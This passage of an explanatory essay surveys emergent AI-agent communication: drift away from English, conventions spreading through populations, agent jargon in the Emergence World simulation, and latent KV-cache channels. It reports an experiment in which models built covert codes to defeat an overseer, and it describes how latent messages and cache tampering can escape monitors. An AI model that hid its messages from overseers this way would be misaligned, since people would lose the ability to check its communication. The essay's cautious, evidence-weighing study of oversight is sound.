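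The bots' wording did drift from ordinary language, but the famous lines don't establish that they had a language of their own. Batra's example of five copies illustrates what repetition could mean, but only a test that altered Alice's messages could show whether her repetition meant anything to Bob. Facebook's remedy is more informative because it shows the trade-off from the length example in a real system. The researchers gave the bots an explicit incentive to imitate people, and the bots that wrote readably did somewhat worse at the game.

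In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues studied agents that started with no English. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with it. With a large vocabulary, the agents did well on the objects they had trained on but poorly on new combinations of properties, and their code had little of the structure of human language. When the researchers cut the vocabulary and stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier turns, the code became more like a language, with separate symbols for separate properties.

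Agents that start out using English can still drift away from normal usage. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. When the researchers then trained the pair with a reward based only on the final German, the English in the middle drifted from normal usage. They tried adding two rewards to limit this. The first was for sentences that a model of ordinary English found probable, which kept the English grammatical, but its meaning could still shift. The second was for sentences that matched a picture of the scene, and using both rewards worked best.

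Fluency and accuracy therefore need separate protection. Two agents could use "Thursday is fine" to mean that the price had gone up, and the message would still pass any test of readable English. Reading from the first message helps with the tangram pairs, but it wouldn't help here because the agents would have settled on this usage in training.

### Groups and dialects

A convention between two agents can spread through a larger group. Skyrms models this with the replicator equation, in which a habit becomes more common at a rate that depends on how far its average score exceeds that of the population. Return to the bakery signals, now with a large number of buying and scheduling agents. Let p be the share of buying agents that send 0 for the yard, and q the share of scheduling agents that take it that way. A buying agent with this habit succeeds with probability q, and one with the opposite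 habit succeeds with probability 1 − q. For this game, the equation works out to:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The share p rises when q is above one half and falls when q is below it. The equation for q is the same with p and q swapped. If both shares start above one half, the whole population ends up using 0 for the yard, and if both start below, it ends up doing the reverse. An exactly even split could last in theory, but the slightest imbalance would end it.

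Two such populations that never talk to each other can develop different dialects. Each follows its own equation from its own starting point, so one may settle on 0 for the yard and the other on 0 for the street. Each convention works within its own population, but when a buying agent from one deals with a scheduling agent from the other, every delivery goes to the wrong entrance.

Groups of language models can settle on a shared convention without further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, but the agent wasn't told that it belonged to a group.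 Even so, groups using three of the four models settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while groups using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Which letters won depended partly on the agents' preferences. When the full alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. A person might well have guessed this. Other preferences arose only through interaction. In a version with just Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3 per cent of the time by the third.

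The cause was a quirk in how the model responded to its own history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Matches on M then became more frequent, which strengthened the preference. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would have found no bias and could not have predicted which letter the group would settle on.

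Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Among the models, the threshold ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, so a single added agent could change the usage of all the others. Some groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

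None of these groups became opaque, because anyone could see that they had all settled on M, which didn't stand for anything. The experiment shows how a usage spreads once some agents have it. It couldn't show dialects forming, because agents were paired at random and so couldn't form neighbourhoods with their own habits.

In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019), Graesser, Cho and Kiela trained agents to communicate through reinforcement learning and controlled which communities were in contact. When they arranged the communities in a chain, neighbouring communities understood each other better than distant ones did. When two communities of similar size came into contact, they could end up with a new, simpler language.

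Those agents were small networks that had never learned a human language, so the result doesn't show whether or how quickly English would split among today's agents. It does suggest that how agents are connected may affect whether they keep a common usage. If every helper reports to the same lead agent, that agent has to understand them all, which should favour a common usage. Teams on separate channels lack that pressure. A supervisor who has learned one team's shorthand would have to test whether the same expressions mean the same thing in another team.

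## Experiments in which language-model agents became hard to read

The language models that settled on a letter or a set of invented names remained easy for people to follow, but in 2026 several research teams reported agents that became hard to follow. Some of these agents changed their wording because they had to save time, and others because they were told to invent a code. One large group had neither reason and had only shared a simulated town for about two weeks.

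### Agents short of time

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for building situations that agents can handle only by communicating. Its main scenario, SaveVeyru, is about a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru that emits sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. One agent is with the alien but knows nothing about its anatomy. The other is a doctor who knows how to treat it but needs the first agent to describe the symptoms. The doctor sends instructions, the first agent reports how the alien responds, and the alien gets worse the longer they take to communicate.

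Veyru medicine has no standard abbreviations, so the agents can't use real doctors' shorthand. According to Schmidt Sciences, by default they also can't run code or reach anything outside the simulated environment.

Over repeated rounds, the agents moved away from ordinary English. In one GlossoGen example, a 151-character instruction shrank to a five-character code. A second task is based on spot the difference, a game in which two players usually describe nearly identical pictures to each other to find the differences. Schmidt Sciences uses messages from the first and fourteenth rounds to show how the agents' wording changed.

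Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents needed three things to develop a new language: pressure to be efficient, strong underlying models, and a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions. (In business, a postmortem is a team's review of a finished job.) The pressure to be efficient creates the same length trade-off as in the bakery example, with the alien's health in place of a price per token.

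These conditions help explain why names didn't get shorter in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiment, which had no stage for the agents to discuss their language. The postmortem is perhaps the least obvious of the three, because the students with the tangram figures settled on their phrases as they went along. Many working teams of agents already have something like a postmortem, such as a shared file where they note what they learned from the last task.

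Once a language existed, new agents learned it from usage alone, and weaker models that could not have developed one could still learn it. A developer who tested only weak models might therefore see no drift, then find these models using a private language after a stronger model joined the team. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on the work of earlier ones. Researchers had previously observed this only in humans.

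If a new agent can learn the language from use, a monitoring model might be able to as well. But the new agents took an active role in learning it, while a monitor usually only reads, like Schober and Clark's overhearers.

### A new language or encoded English

A five-character message that replaces a long instruction can be encoded English rather than part of a new language. If the agents write with 26 letters and 10 digits, two characters are enough for 36 × 36 = 1,296 codes, and five characters allow about 60 million. A doctor who needs only a few hundred instructions could number them and send the number, and anyone with the list could read the message.

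A numbered list has no internal structure, so knowing 99 of its entries doesn't help with the hundredth. Suppose instead that the doctor writes K3 for "cool the third face" and H5 for "heat the fifth face". A new agent that has learned both can work out what K5 and H3 mean. Linguists call a language compositional if the meaning of an expression follows from its parts and how they combine. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their agents' languages, unlike a numbered list, were compositional in this sense and "morphologically productive", meaning that the agents could form new words from existing parts.

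A code whose new words build on one another can still translate easily into English. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text to invent languages for describing sets of pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o defined "zorp" as a cylinder with a matte finish and "plok" as a small cube, often matte. It then defined "snarp" as a zorp and a plok close together. A person could look up the English definition of each word.

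The GlossoGen languages seem to go further than abbreviation, since they have their own rules for forming words. But they don't necessarily express anything English couldn't. The agents started from English, and the tasks concern symptoms, treatments and pictures, which English can describe well enough.

Whether a glossary exists matters more to a supervisor. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the languages as incomprehensible to humans, but the agents agree on their conventions in the postmortems. If they do this in readable English, a person can find the definitions there. A company that stores its agents' task messages but deletes their planning notes could leave its auditors without those definitions.

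### How much an outsider understood

Carmeli and colleagues measured both sides of the comprehension gap. In each round of their game, a sender saw ten pictures and described one of them, and a receiver had to pick it out of the same ten, shown in a different order. Random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The pictures were photographs, flags, or computer-generated scenes of simple geometric objects. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

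Some models coined words even when told to use ordinary language, but almost only when descriptions were limited to one word. Under that limit, GPT-4o invented a word for 46 per cent of the flags and 64 per cent of the geometric scenes. It described one photograph as "Surfdog". When it could use two words, it almost never invented any.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language, it did better than with plain English. Receivers picked the right flag 89 per cent of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79 per cent for natural language of that length. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points lower on the flags and 30 to 40 lower on the geometric scenes when receivers didn't know about the invented language.

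In another condition, the sender had to invent a code that the receiver could understand but an uninformed overseer could not. The overseer was a model that saw the same pictures and description but tried to read the code as natural language. In the following results, GPT-4o played all three roles.

| Pictures | Receiver with the sender's code | Receiver with its own code | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
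| Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Geometric scenes | 85% | 56% | 25% |

The comprehension gap between the informed receiver and the overseer was 45 points for flags, 49 for photographs and 60 for geometric scenes. The overseer still did much better than chance, so the code only partly hid the descriptions.

The middle column is more surprising. This receiver never saw the sender's code and had only invented its own for the same pictures, yet it understood the sender better than the overseer did. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that similar models tend to invent similar codes, and their results for Qwen, a model from Alibaba, support this. On flags, a Qwen receiver with its own code understood a Qwen sender 59 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was much better at the game in plain English. An overseer may therefore do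 better if it is built on the same model as the agents.

The researchers also had 15 people play the receiver, with GPT-4o as the sender and synthetic flags as the pictures. Without access to the invented languages, the participants picked the right flag 85 per cent of the time from natural-language descriptions, 43 per cent from one-word descriptions in the concise language, and 31 per cent from the covert code. GPT-4o, also without access to them, scored 97, 71 and 53 per cent.

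The participants were 12 points behind GPT-4o even in plain English. The gap grew to 28 points with the concise language and 22 with the covert code, increases of only 16 and 10 points. The concise descriptions were a single word long, while the others could use five, so brevity alone may explain some of the difficulty. However, the participants were about 67 points behind a receiver that had the code.

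That larger figure shows how much the dictionary matters. GPT-4o's covert codes had about 17 elements on average. In one of them, "Plo Rond Cen" described a light-blue flag with yellow ovals in the centre. The experiment didn't test how well people would do with the dictionary, or after seeing the answers to a few dozen rounds. It does show that a code can be unreadable to someone who has had neither kind of help, and that the models could produce such a code on request.

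In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether partners act on such signals. Pairs of agents played four standard games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Before choosing, the agents had to send each other ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning. In separate control games, a program supplied random numbers in the same format. The study covered 26,880 games and four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

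In single-round games, the agents' choices depended on the numbers their partners wrote but not on the random ones. The partners' numbers often repeated values from the game's payoffs, and people found them hard to interpret. Communication therefore affected the agents' choices, which satisfies one part of the definition of interactional opacity. But its effect on cooperation varied between models without a clear pattern. An agent can react to a number without understanding what its partner meant by it, and the partner may not have meant anything specific.

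### Jargon without an instruction

The agents in these experiments had a reason to write differently, because they were short of time or because the researchers had asked them to. Emergence World, a simulation run by the company Emergence AI, is closer to an ordinary deployment in this respect. Its agents were not told to invent expressions or rewarded for doing so, according to *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026). Baronchelli also worked on the experiment in which groups of agents settled on a letter.

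Emergence AI ran the simulation twice. The company's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes the first run, which lasted 15 days and had five parallel worlds with ten agents each. Only the underlying model differed between worlds. The agents had roles such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, and rules prohibited theft, violence and deception. The results that attracted attention concerned the agents' behaviour, including theft and arson.

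The findings about language come from the second run, which lasted 16 days and had eight worlds, again with ten agents in each. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that seven of the worlds each used a single model and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, could visit more than 34 locations, and received real news and New York's weather. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that this run had a working economy with a central bank and a reputation system, and that the agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models.

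In several worlds, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose within the first few days. It approached 55 per cent in the Gemini world and 50 per cent in the GPT world, exceeded 40 per cent in the Claude world, and reached 20 per cent in the DeepSeek world. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, it stayed below 5 per cent for almost the whole time. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

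The researchers worked out what several of the agents' phrases meant. In the GPT world, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean a verified absence of a signal that counted as evidence in itself. For example, an agent might report a clean null after searching the complete payment records for a transfer and finding nothing, but not after searching only half of them. In the Claude world, agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it. In the mixed world, they used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settled a dispute.

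According to Baronchelli, one agent would introduce an expression, others would adopt it, and they would soon use it without explaining it. Some expressions became patterns for new ones. For instance, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", using "cold" as in "cold read". This resembles how words were built in the GlossoGen languages, except that the parts here are ordinary English words.

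Phrases like these probably account for only some of the unintelligible messages. The 850,000 calls average about 106,000 for each of the eight worlds. Not every call produced a message, but unless messages were very rare, 863 uses of "clean null" can't explain why half of the messages in the GPT world were unreadable. Repetition also doesn't make a phrase opaque. The best-known coinage, a warning that "the ledger remembers", occurred about 5,000 times, and its meaning is fairly easy to guess. SmarterArticles attributes it to agents running on a Mistral model, whose world was one of the two most readable.

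Much of the difficulty seems to come from dense combinations of familiar words. One DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles notes that demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset and that "ghosted" is common internet slang, so it describes the wording as compression that a reader can partly recover. Fernández de Lis, however, lists the same phrase among those the researchers could not decipher. Both accounts may be right, because a reader can know every word and still not know what the valve is or what is supposed to be done about it.

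### What the percentages rest on

Fernández de Lis says the researchers judged the messages' intelligibility, while SmarterArticles says human reviewers did. The result would depend on the judges' background and on whether they had read a world's messages from the first day. Knowing how often two reviewers agreed would also help in interpreting the 55 per cent figure.

The ranking of the models is weaker evidence than the shares, because each model had only one world. Conventions can grow out of small accidents, as in Skyrms's models, so a second Gemini world might have stayed readable and a second Mistral world might have become hard to read. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that dealt with this problem by running a society of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions and using the variation between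 runs to identify stable features.

The picture experiment is another reason to be cautious about the ranking. When Carmeli and colleagues limited natural-language descriptions to one word, Mistral's Pixtral coined words for flags and photographs more often than GPT-4o did, yet Mistral's world in the simulation was among the easiest to read. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison offers little support for the idea that some companies' models generally tend to become opaque.

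Outside researchers have had limited ways to check the results. In September 2026, SmarterArticles reported that Emergence AI had released the agents' profiles, rules and replays of the worlds, but had announced and not yet released the full records of the agents' tool calls, on which the language findings depend. A separate team that wanted to build on the first run asked the company for the simulation's software on 30 October. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the team received no reply before finishing its study, so it built its own smaller version.

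That team did have the logs of the first run and learned from them, for example, that nobody ever enforced the reports agents made about each other. With comparable logs from the second run, an outside team could check whether one agent's warning to another about the ledger changed anything.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict, a business publication, describes it as a builder of autonomous agents and orchestration systems for companies. Evidence that agents become unreadable when left alone gives customers a reason to pay for better control over them. This interest doesn't show that the company's count of unintelligible messages is wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent count.

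### Whether the agents meant to exclude people

The title of Fernández de Lis's article attributes a purpose to the agents, and other headlines described the agents' communication as secret, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). The full headline of Miranda's *La IA ya creó su propio idioma secreto* (2026) adds that experts could not decipher the language, although the researchers had published meanings for several of its phrases.

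The reported findings fit several ordinary explanations, and none shows that the agents in Emergence World wanted to keep people from understanding them. The agents worked together for days and built up a shared history, which lets people use shorter descriptions too. They also had a reputation system, so they often had to discuss who had checked a claim and who stood behind it. "Cold read" and "name-first" are useful terms for that, and they would not be sensible choices for an agent trying to avoid scrutiny.

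Fernández de Lis mentions episodes of deliberate deception in the simulation, but an agent can deceive in plain English. To show that the agents used the jargon to hide something, researchers would need evidence such as a chain of thought in which an agent chose a phrase for secrecy. They could also tell some agents that people were reading and others that nobody was, then compare how they wrote. If only the first group became obscure, concealment would be a much better explanation.

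Carmeli and colleagues' covert codes are a different case, because the researchers' prompt told the models to communicate secretly. The experiment is therefore evidence about what models can do when asked to hide their meaning, but not about how often they would do so without being asked.

Agents have also developed shorthand outside planned experiments on language. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, agents taking part in OpenAI evaluations developed shorthand and rules to coordinate their work on a shared message board. Baronchelli recounts this from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood. Agents can therefore develop working conventions during harmful activity, but using shorthand is not in itself evidence that they were trying to keep people from reading their messages.

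### Comparing the experiments

The experiments provide different parts of the evidence needed to establish interactional opacity.

| Experiment | What changed the wording | What outsiders made of it | Evidence from partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaveVeyru | Time pressure and agreed conventions | Incomprehensible to humans | New agents learned the language from use |
| Picture game with covert code | Instruction to be opaque | People chose correctly 31% of the time | GPT-4o chose correctly 85–98% of the time with the code |
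| Games with number messages | Instruction to send only numbers | Hard for people to interpret | Choices depended on the numbers |
| Emergence World 2 | No instruction or reward | Under 5% to about 55% of messages unintelligible | Agents adopted each other's phrases |

The picture game demonstrates opacity most clearly because it measures what partners and outsiders each understood, but the condition was artificial and the outsiders had no chance to learn the code. SaveVeyru is stronger evidence that opacity can develop as a by-product, because its agents were trying to save time. Its three conditions are also plausible in real work, where developers pay for tokens, choose strong models for difficult tasks and let agents record lessons for next time.

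Emergence World 2 is the most realistic of the four experiments in its length and variety, and the hardest to interpret. The agents may have understood the messages that the researchers could not decipher and used them to communicate efficiently, or they may have understood them little better than the researchers did. Phrases such as "mouthless action-change" may have as little content as Claude Opus 4's spiral emoji. The spread of "cold read" suggests that at least some of the jargon was useful. Asking an agent's partner about the undeciphered messages would help to show how much of the other jargon was useful.

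In all four experiments, agents wrote all the messages and people only read them afterwards. *Shaping Shared Languages*, a 2025 study, compared artificial languages that developed between people, between language models, and in mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably. The models' languages differed subtly from the people's, but mixed pairs ended up with vocabularies more like the human ones.

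## Messages made of symbols and vectors instead of sentences

Some engineers would rather agents didn't write to each other in sentences, because one model has to produce each sentence token by token and another has to read it. This takes time, costs money and may lose detail. These engineers deliberately design communication without a human reader in mind, whereas the jargon in Emergence World arose without a plan.

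### The case against natural language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, set out the argument most fully. It starts from how a language model works. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that change those numbers. Engineers call the output of a layer a hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The argument has three premises:

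1. Models compute with vectors that have thousands of dimensions, not with words.
2. Text is a lossy projection of these vectors. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't work back from the sentence to the sender's state.
3. The losses build up. Each agent acts on a slightly wrong estimate of its partner's state and bases its next message on that estimate, so the agents drift apart.

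Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents should exchange their states more directly and that developers should train models for this from the start. They support the premises with theory and with other researchers' reports of agents that lost track of their goals or announced work they hadn't done.

The first premise is true, but each model has its own vectors. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one model a passage with the answer to a question blanked out, along with access to the internal state of another model that had read the full passage. When the two were copies of the same model, the share of correct answers rose from 18 to 55.5 per cent without training, and to 69.5 per cent with some. When the other model came from a different family, no version of the method got more than 8 per cent right. Text has an advantage here because, as Deng and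 colleagues point out, it is the only representation all models share.

The information lost in text matters only if the receiver needs it. The bakery's scheduling agent needs only the number of sacks, the day and the hour from the buying agent. Between copies of the same model, the loss comes from sending a summary rather than from using words, and it is avoidable in principle. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that relies on the fact that a model computes the same internal state whenever it processes the same tokens. If the buying agent forwarded everything it had read and written, a copy of the same model could therefore rebuild its state.

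The third premise is the weakest. Zhou and colleagues measure total loss by adding up each round's squared distance between an agent's state and the estimate recovered from its message. This sum grows even if communication never gets worse. With a constant loss of 0.1 per round, it reaches 1 after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred. Partners can also correct misunderstandings, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did when they sorted the tangram cards.

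Errors can spread through text, as o3's invented contact list did in the AI Village, and a false belief could also spread through vectors. *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that communicate with a mixture of text and vectors. If the agents didn't first learn individually to produce stable messages, noise in their vectors spread between agents and across rounds. The variant that used the fewest tokens also lost accuracy, which suggests that text helped the agents keep track of the conversation.

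### How much a vector can hold

The usual argument for vectors is that they can hold far more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,950 tokens.

This figure depends heavily on how one counts. Zou and colleagues assume that each dimension can take only three values, because a feature is absent, present in a positive sense, or present in a negative one. This assumption alone reduces the capacity of a 4,096-dimensional vector to a tenth, or 4,096 × log₂(3) ≈ 6,490 bits. For Qwen3-8B, which has vectors of this size and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 377 tokens.

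Neither number measures how much information a message conveys. If the bakery can order up to 128 sacks, on any of eight days, at any of eight hours, there are 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192 possible orders, so 13 bits are enough to specify one. In principle, a single token could specify the order if both agents had memorised a code with 8,192 entries. A 65,536-bit vector wouldn't specify it any more precisely.

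*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods for sending internal states, also warns that a rich representation does not necessarily carry useful information. Compression experiments support this. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions in the data one agent passes to another. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) report that compressed messages can do as well as full ones, or better, on several benchmarks.

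### Symbol systems that agents invent and select

A less radical design keeps written messages but drops the requirement that people can read them. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, several agents invent compact systems of symbols for reasoning, test them on problems, and keep those that lead to correct answers with few tokens. For each new question, another language model can pick one system, combine several, or allow more reasoning steps if the question is hard. This method used about a third to a sixth as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with similar accuracy.

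As with the original score in the bakery example, the selection process gives no credit for readability.

In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a score that does include something like readability. They wanted to make large simulations of social media cheaper to run, so they first grouped words with similar meanings and kept the short, common ones in each group. This cut the model's vocabulary to between a quarter and three-eighths of its original size.

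They then evolved rules for writing concisely. They started with ten sets of rules, such as one that told agents to leave out unnecessary parts of a sentence, and had agents hold conversations under each. They scored the conversations on token use, how well the agents stayed in character, and how expressive the language was. In each round, the researchers kept the best five sets, and a language model combined and altered them to produce five more. After five rounds, they used the winning rules in simulations of rumours and of opinion on social movements.

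The agents' replies became 20 per cent shorter in one simulation and 25 per cent shorter in the other, with no loss of accuracy. But the prompts, which account for most of the tokens, shrank by less than 5 per cent, so the total number of tokens fell only slightly. The rules alone shortened replies more than the rules and the smaller vocabulary did together, so in effect most of the benefit came from telling agents to be brief.

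The result is still ordinary English. In a simulated discussion of the MeToo movement, one agent wrote, "Solidarity in black is a powerful statement. Hope it sparks real change." Mou and colleagues had included expressiveness in the score partly to stop the language from becoming too abstract. They also tried KQML, a formal language engineers designed for software agents before language models existed, and found that a formal notation isn't necessarily compact. KQML used 15 per cent more tokens than ordinary English in the rumour simulation and 7 per cent fewer in the other.

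### Passing on a model's internal state

Latent communication replaces written messages between agents with models' internal representations. Most of the leading methods send a key-value (KV) cache, which is a model's working memory of what it has processed. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens give that token, and the value contains the information passed to them. The cache stores both so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

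Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, works as follows. Four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of picking a token, it takes its last hidden state, adjusts it with a fixed matrix so that it resembles a normal input, and feeds it back in. It repeats this for a set number of steps, often 40 to 80.
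3. The program copies the planner's whole cache, including these wordless steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn. Only the solver writes text, which is the final answer.

The system needs no extra training. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, agents working in sequence were on average 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model. Most of that gain came from using a team. Compared with the same team communicating in text, accuracy improved by 2.8 per cent when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6 per cent when specialists reported to a summariser. The efficiency gains were larger, with 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast.

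When two models differ, the sender's cache must be converted into a form the receiver can use. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to do this while leaving both language models unchanged. Both models read the same question. The network converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's own, and a gate at each layer controls whether that layer receives the addition. *Cache-to-Cache* reports accuracy about 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models communicate in text, and answers 2.5 times as fast.

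The cache method is faster mainly because the sender doesn't have to write a text message. In one test, a pair of small models took 1,596 milliseconds to answer a question when they communicated in text, and the sender spent 1,312 of those writing an 80-token message. With the cache method, the whole process took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert and merge the caches.

Later work has made the translators smaller and extended them to agents that have read different things. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, report that a 13-megabyte translator can be more accurate than Cache-to-Cache's 956-megabyte one. When the agents had different contexts, the method was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that, in one setting, its translator beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model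 pair.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

A receiver may score higher with a latent channel even if it learns nothing from its partner, because training a translator also changes how the receiver answers questions. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Draft-KV* by replacing each message with one the sender had produced for an unrelated question.

| Method and test | Gain over receiver alone | Gain over a swapped message |
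|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 12.29 points | −0.47 points |
| Cache-to-Cache, school science | 15.44 points | 0.42 points |
| LatentMAS, school science | 4.86 points | 0.60 points |
| Draft-KV, general knowledge | 40.59 points | 41.64 points |

The rows show that with Cache-to-Cache, a message about the wrong question helped almost as much as one about the right question. Wu and colleagues also found that replacing the sender with more capable models raised the sender's own accuracy by about 30 points but the pair's by only 3.5. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because they use different pairs of models.

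Zhang and Emu found that a latent message in LatentMAS can have two opposing effects that nearly cancel out. On school mathematics problems, adding a message about another problem lowered one model's accuracy by 6.17 points. Having the right content recovered 5.17 of those points, so the correct message lowered accuracy by only 1 point overall. With a larger model, both effects changed direction. The samples were small, at 100 problems for the first model and 60 for the second, but they are enough to show that a message can have effects that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) reports that in four of seven groups of tests, input changes with no information about the answer offered more potential improvement than Cache-to-Cache messages did.

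People can't read a Cache-to-Cache message, but if swapping it makes no difference, the receiver isn't getting much from it either, so it is a poor example of interactional opacity. Draft-KV is a much clearer example. Its sender drafts an answer and passes on the keys and values it computed while drafting. With an eight-billion-parameter sender, a half-billion-parameter receiver answered 78 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 37 per cent alone and 36 per cent with swapped messages.

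Draft-KV also did better than sending the same draft as text, by 5.85 points on average when both models saw the same question. This is some of the best evidence that text can lose something useful. It is consistent with the point about copies of one model, because a small receiver can't rebuild a larger model's state from that model's words. However, Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which latent communication matched text but never surpassed it.

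### What an observer can recover

When agents use an invented symbol system, a supervisor still has a written record and can search it, count how often a symbol occurs, and compare its uses. If the developer keeps the descriptions of the symbol systems the router chooses from, they may serve as a dictionary. An overseer built on the same model as the agents might also guess some meanings, as Carmeli and colleagues' experiments with covert codes suggest.

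In latent communication, the record consists of numbers that a person cannot interpret. How much a tool can recover depends on where the numbers came from. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) distinguishes two parts of a LatentMAS cache. Entries for the input correspond to known tokens, so an observer who has the sender's input can read that part. The wordless steps produce entries that correspond to no tokens and exist only as vectors.

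Vectors that come from text can sometimes be turned back into it. As part of its training, Draft-KV's receiver learned to reproduce a passage from the sender's states alone. An observer could train a similar decoder and check its output against the original text. Wordless steps have no original text to check against, so even a fluent translation of them would be hard to verify.

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for LatentMAS in which each agent produces its wordless steps as usual and also writes a text response from the same context. The next agent receives only the vectors, while a person can read the text. In one example question, a doll cost as much as three action figures. The refiner's text wrongly added the price of a toy car, and the solver's final answer contained the same mistake, so in this case the text would have led an investigator to the error.

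The researchers checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. This makes the text useful for finding faults, but it isn't a translation of the vectors. The same model produces both from the same problem, so both may be wrong at once even if they contain different things. A stronger test would change the vectors, leave the context alone, and see whether the text changed to match.

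Readable text beside a latent message can also give false reassurance. Liu cites experiments by Brito and Baquero (2026) in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with the cache. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that unreadable messages may still contain sensitive information. If the bakery's agent passed its cache to the supplier, the baker couldn't tell by looking whether it included a customer's address.

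### How far such systems are in use

Latent communication remains a research technique. In August 2026, *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* stated that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language, and Deng and colleagues said much the same in October. The experiments by Zou, Fu, Wu and their colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on exam questions and short programming tasks, so they don't show how the methods would perform in a large team of agents that works for days.

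One practical obstacle is that the program has to read and alter the models' internal states, which usually requires open weights or control over both models. Deng and colleagues also found that the two models' states may have to match very closely. On a scale where 1 means that two caches point in the same direction, a reader trained on its own model's states could still use a sender's cache at 0.9994 but did no better than a control at 0.9933.

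Moving the data also takes time. Liu gives a condition for when latent communication is faster:

time saved > setup time + size ÷ bandwidth + time to convert + time to insert

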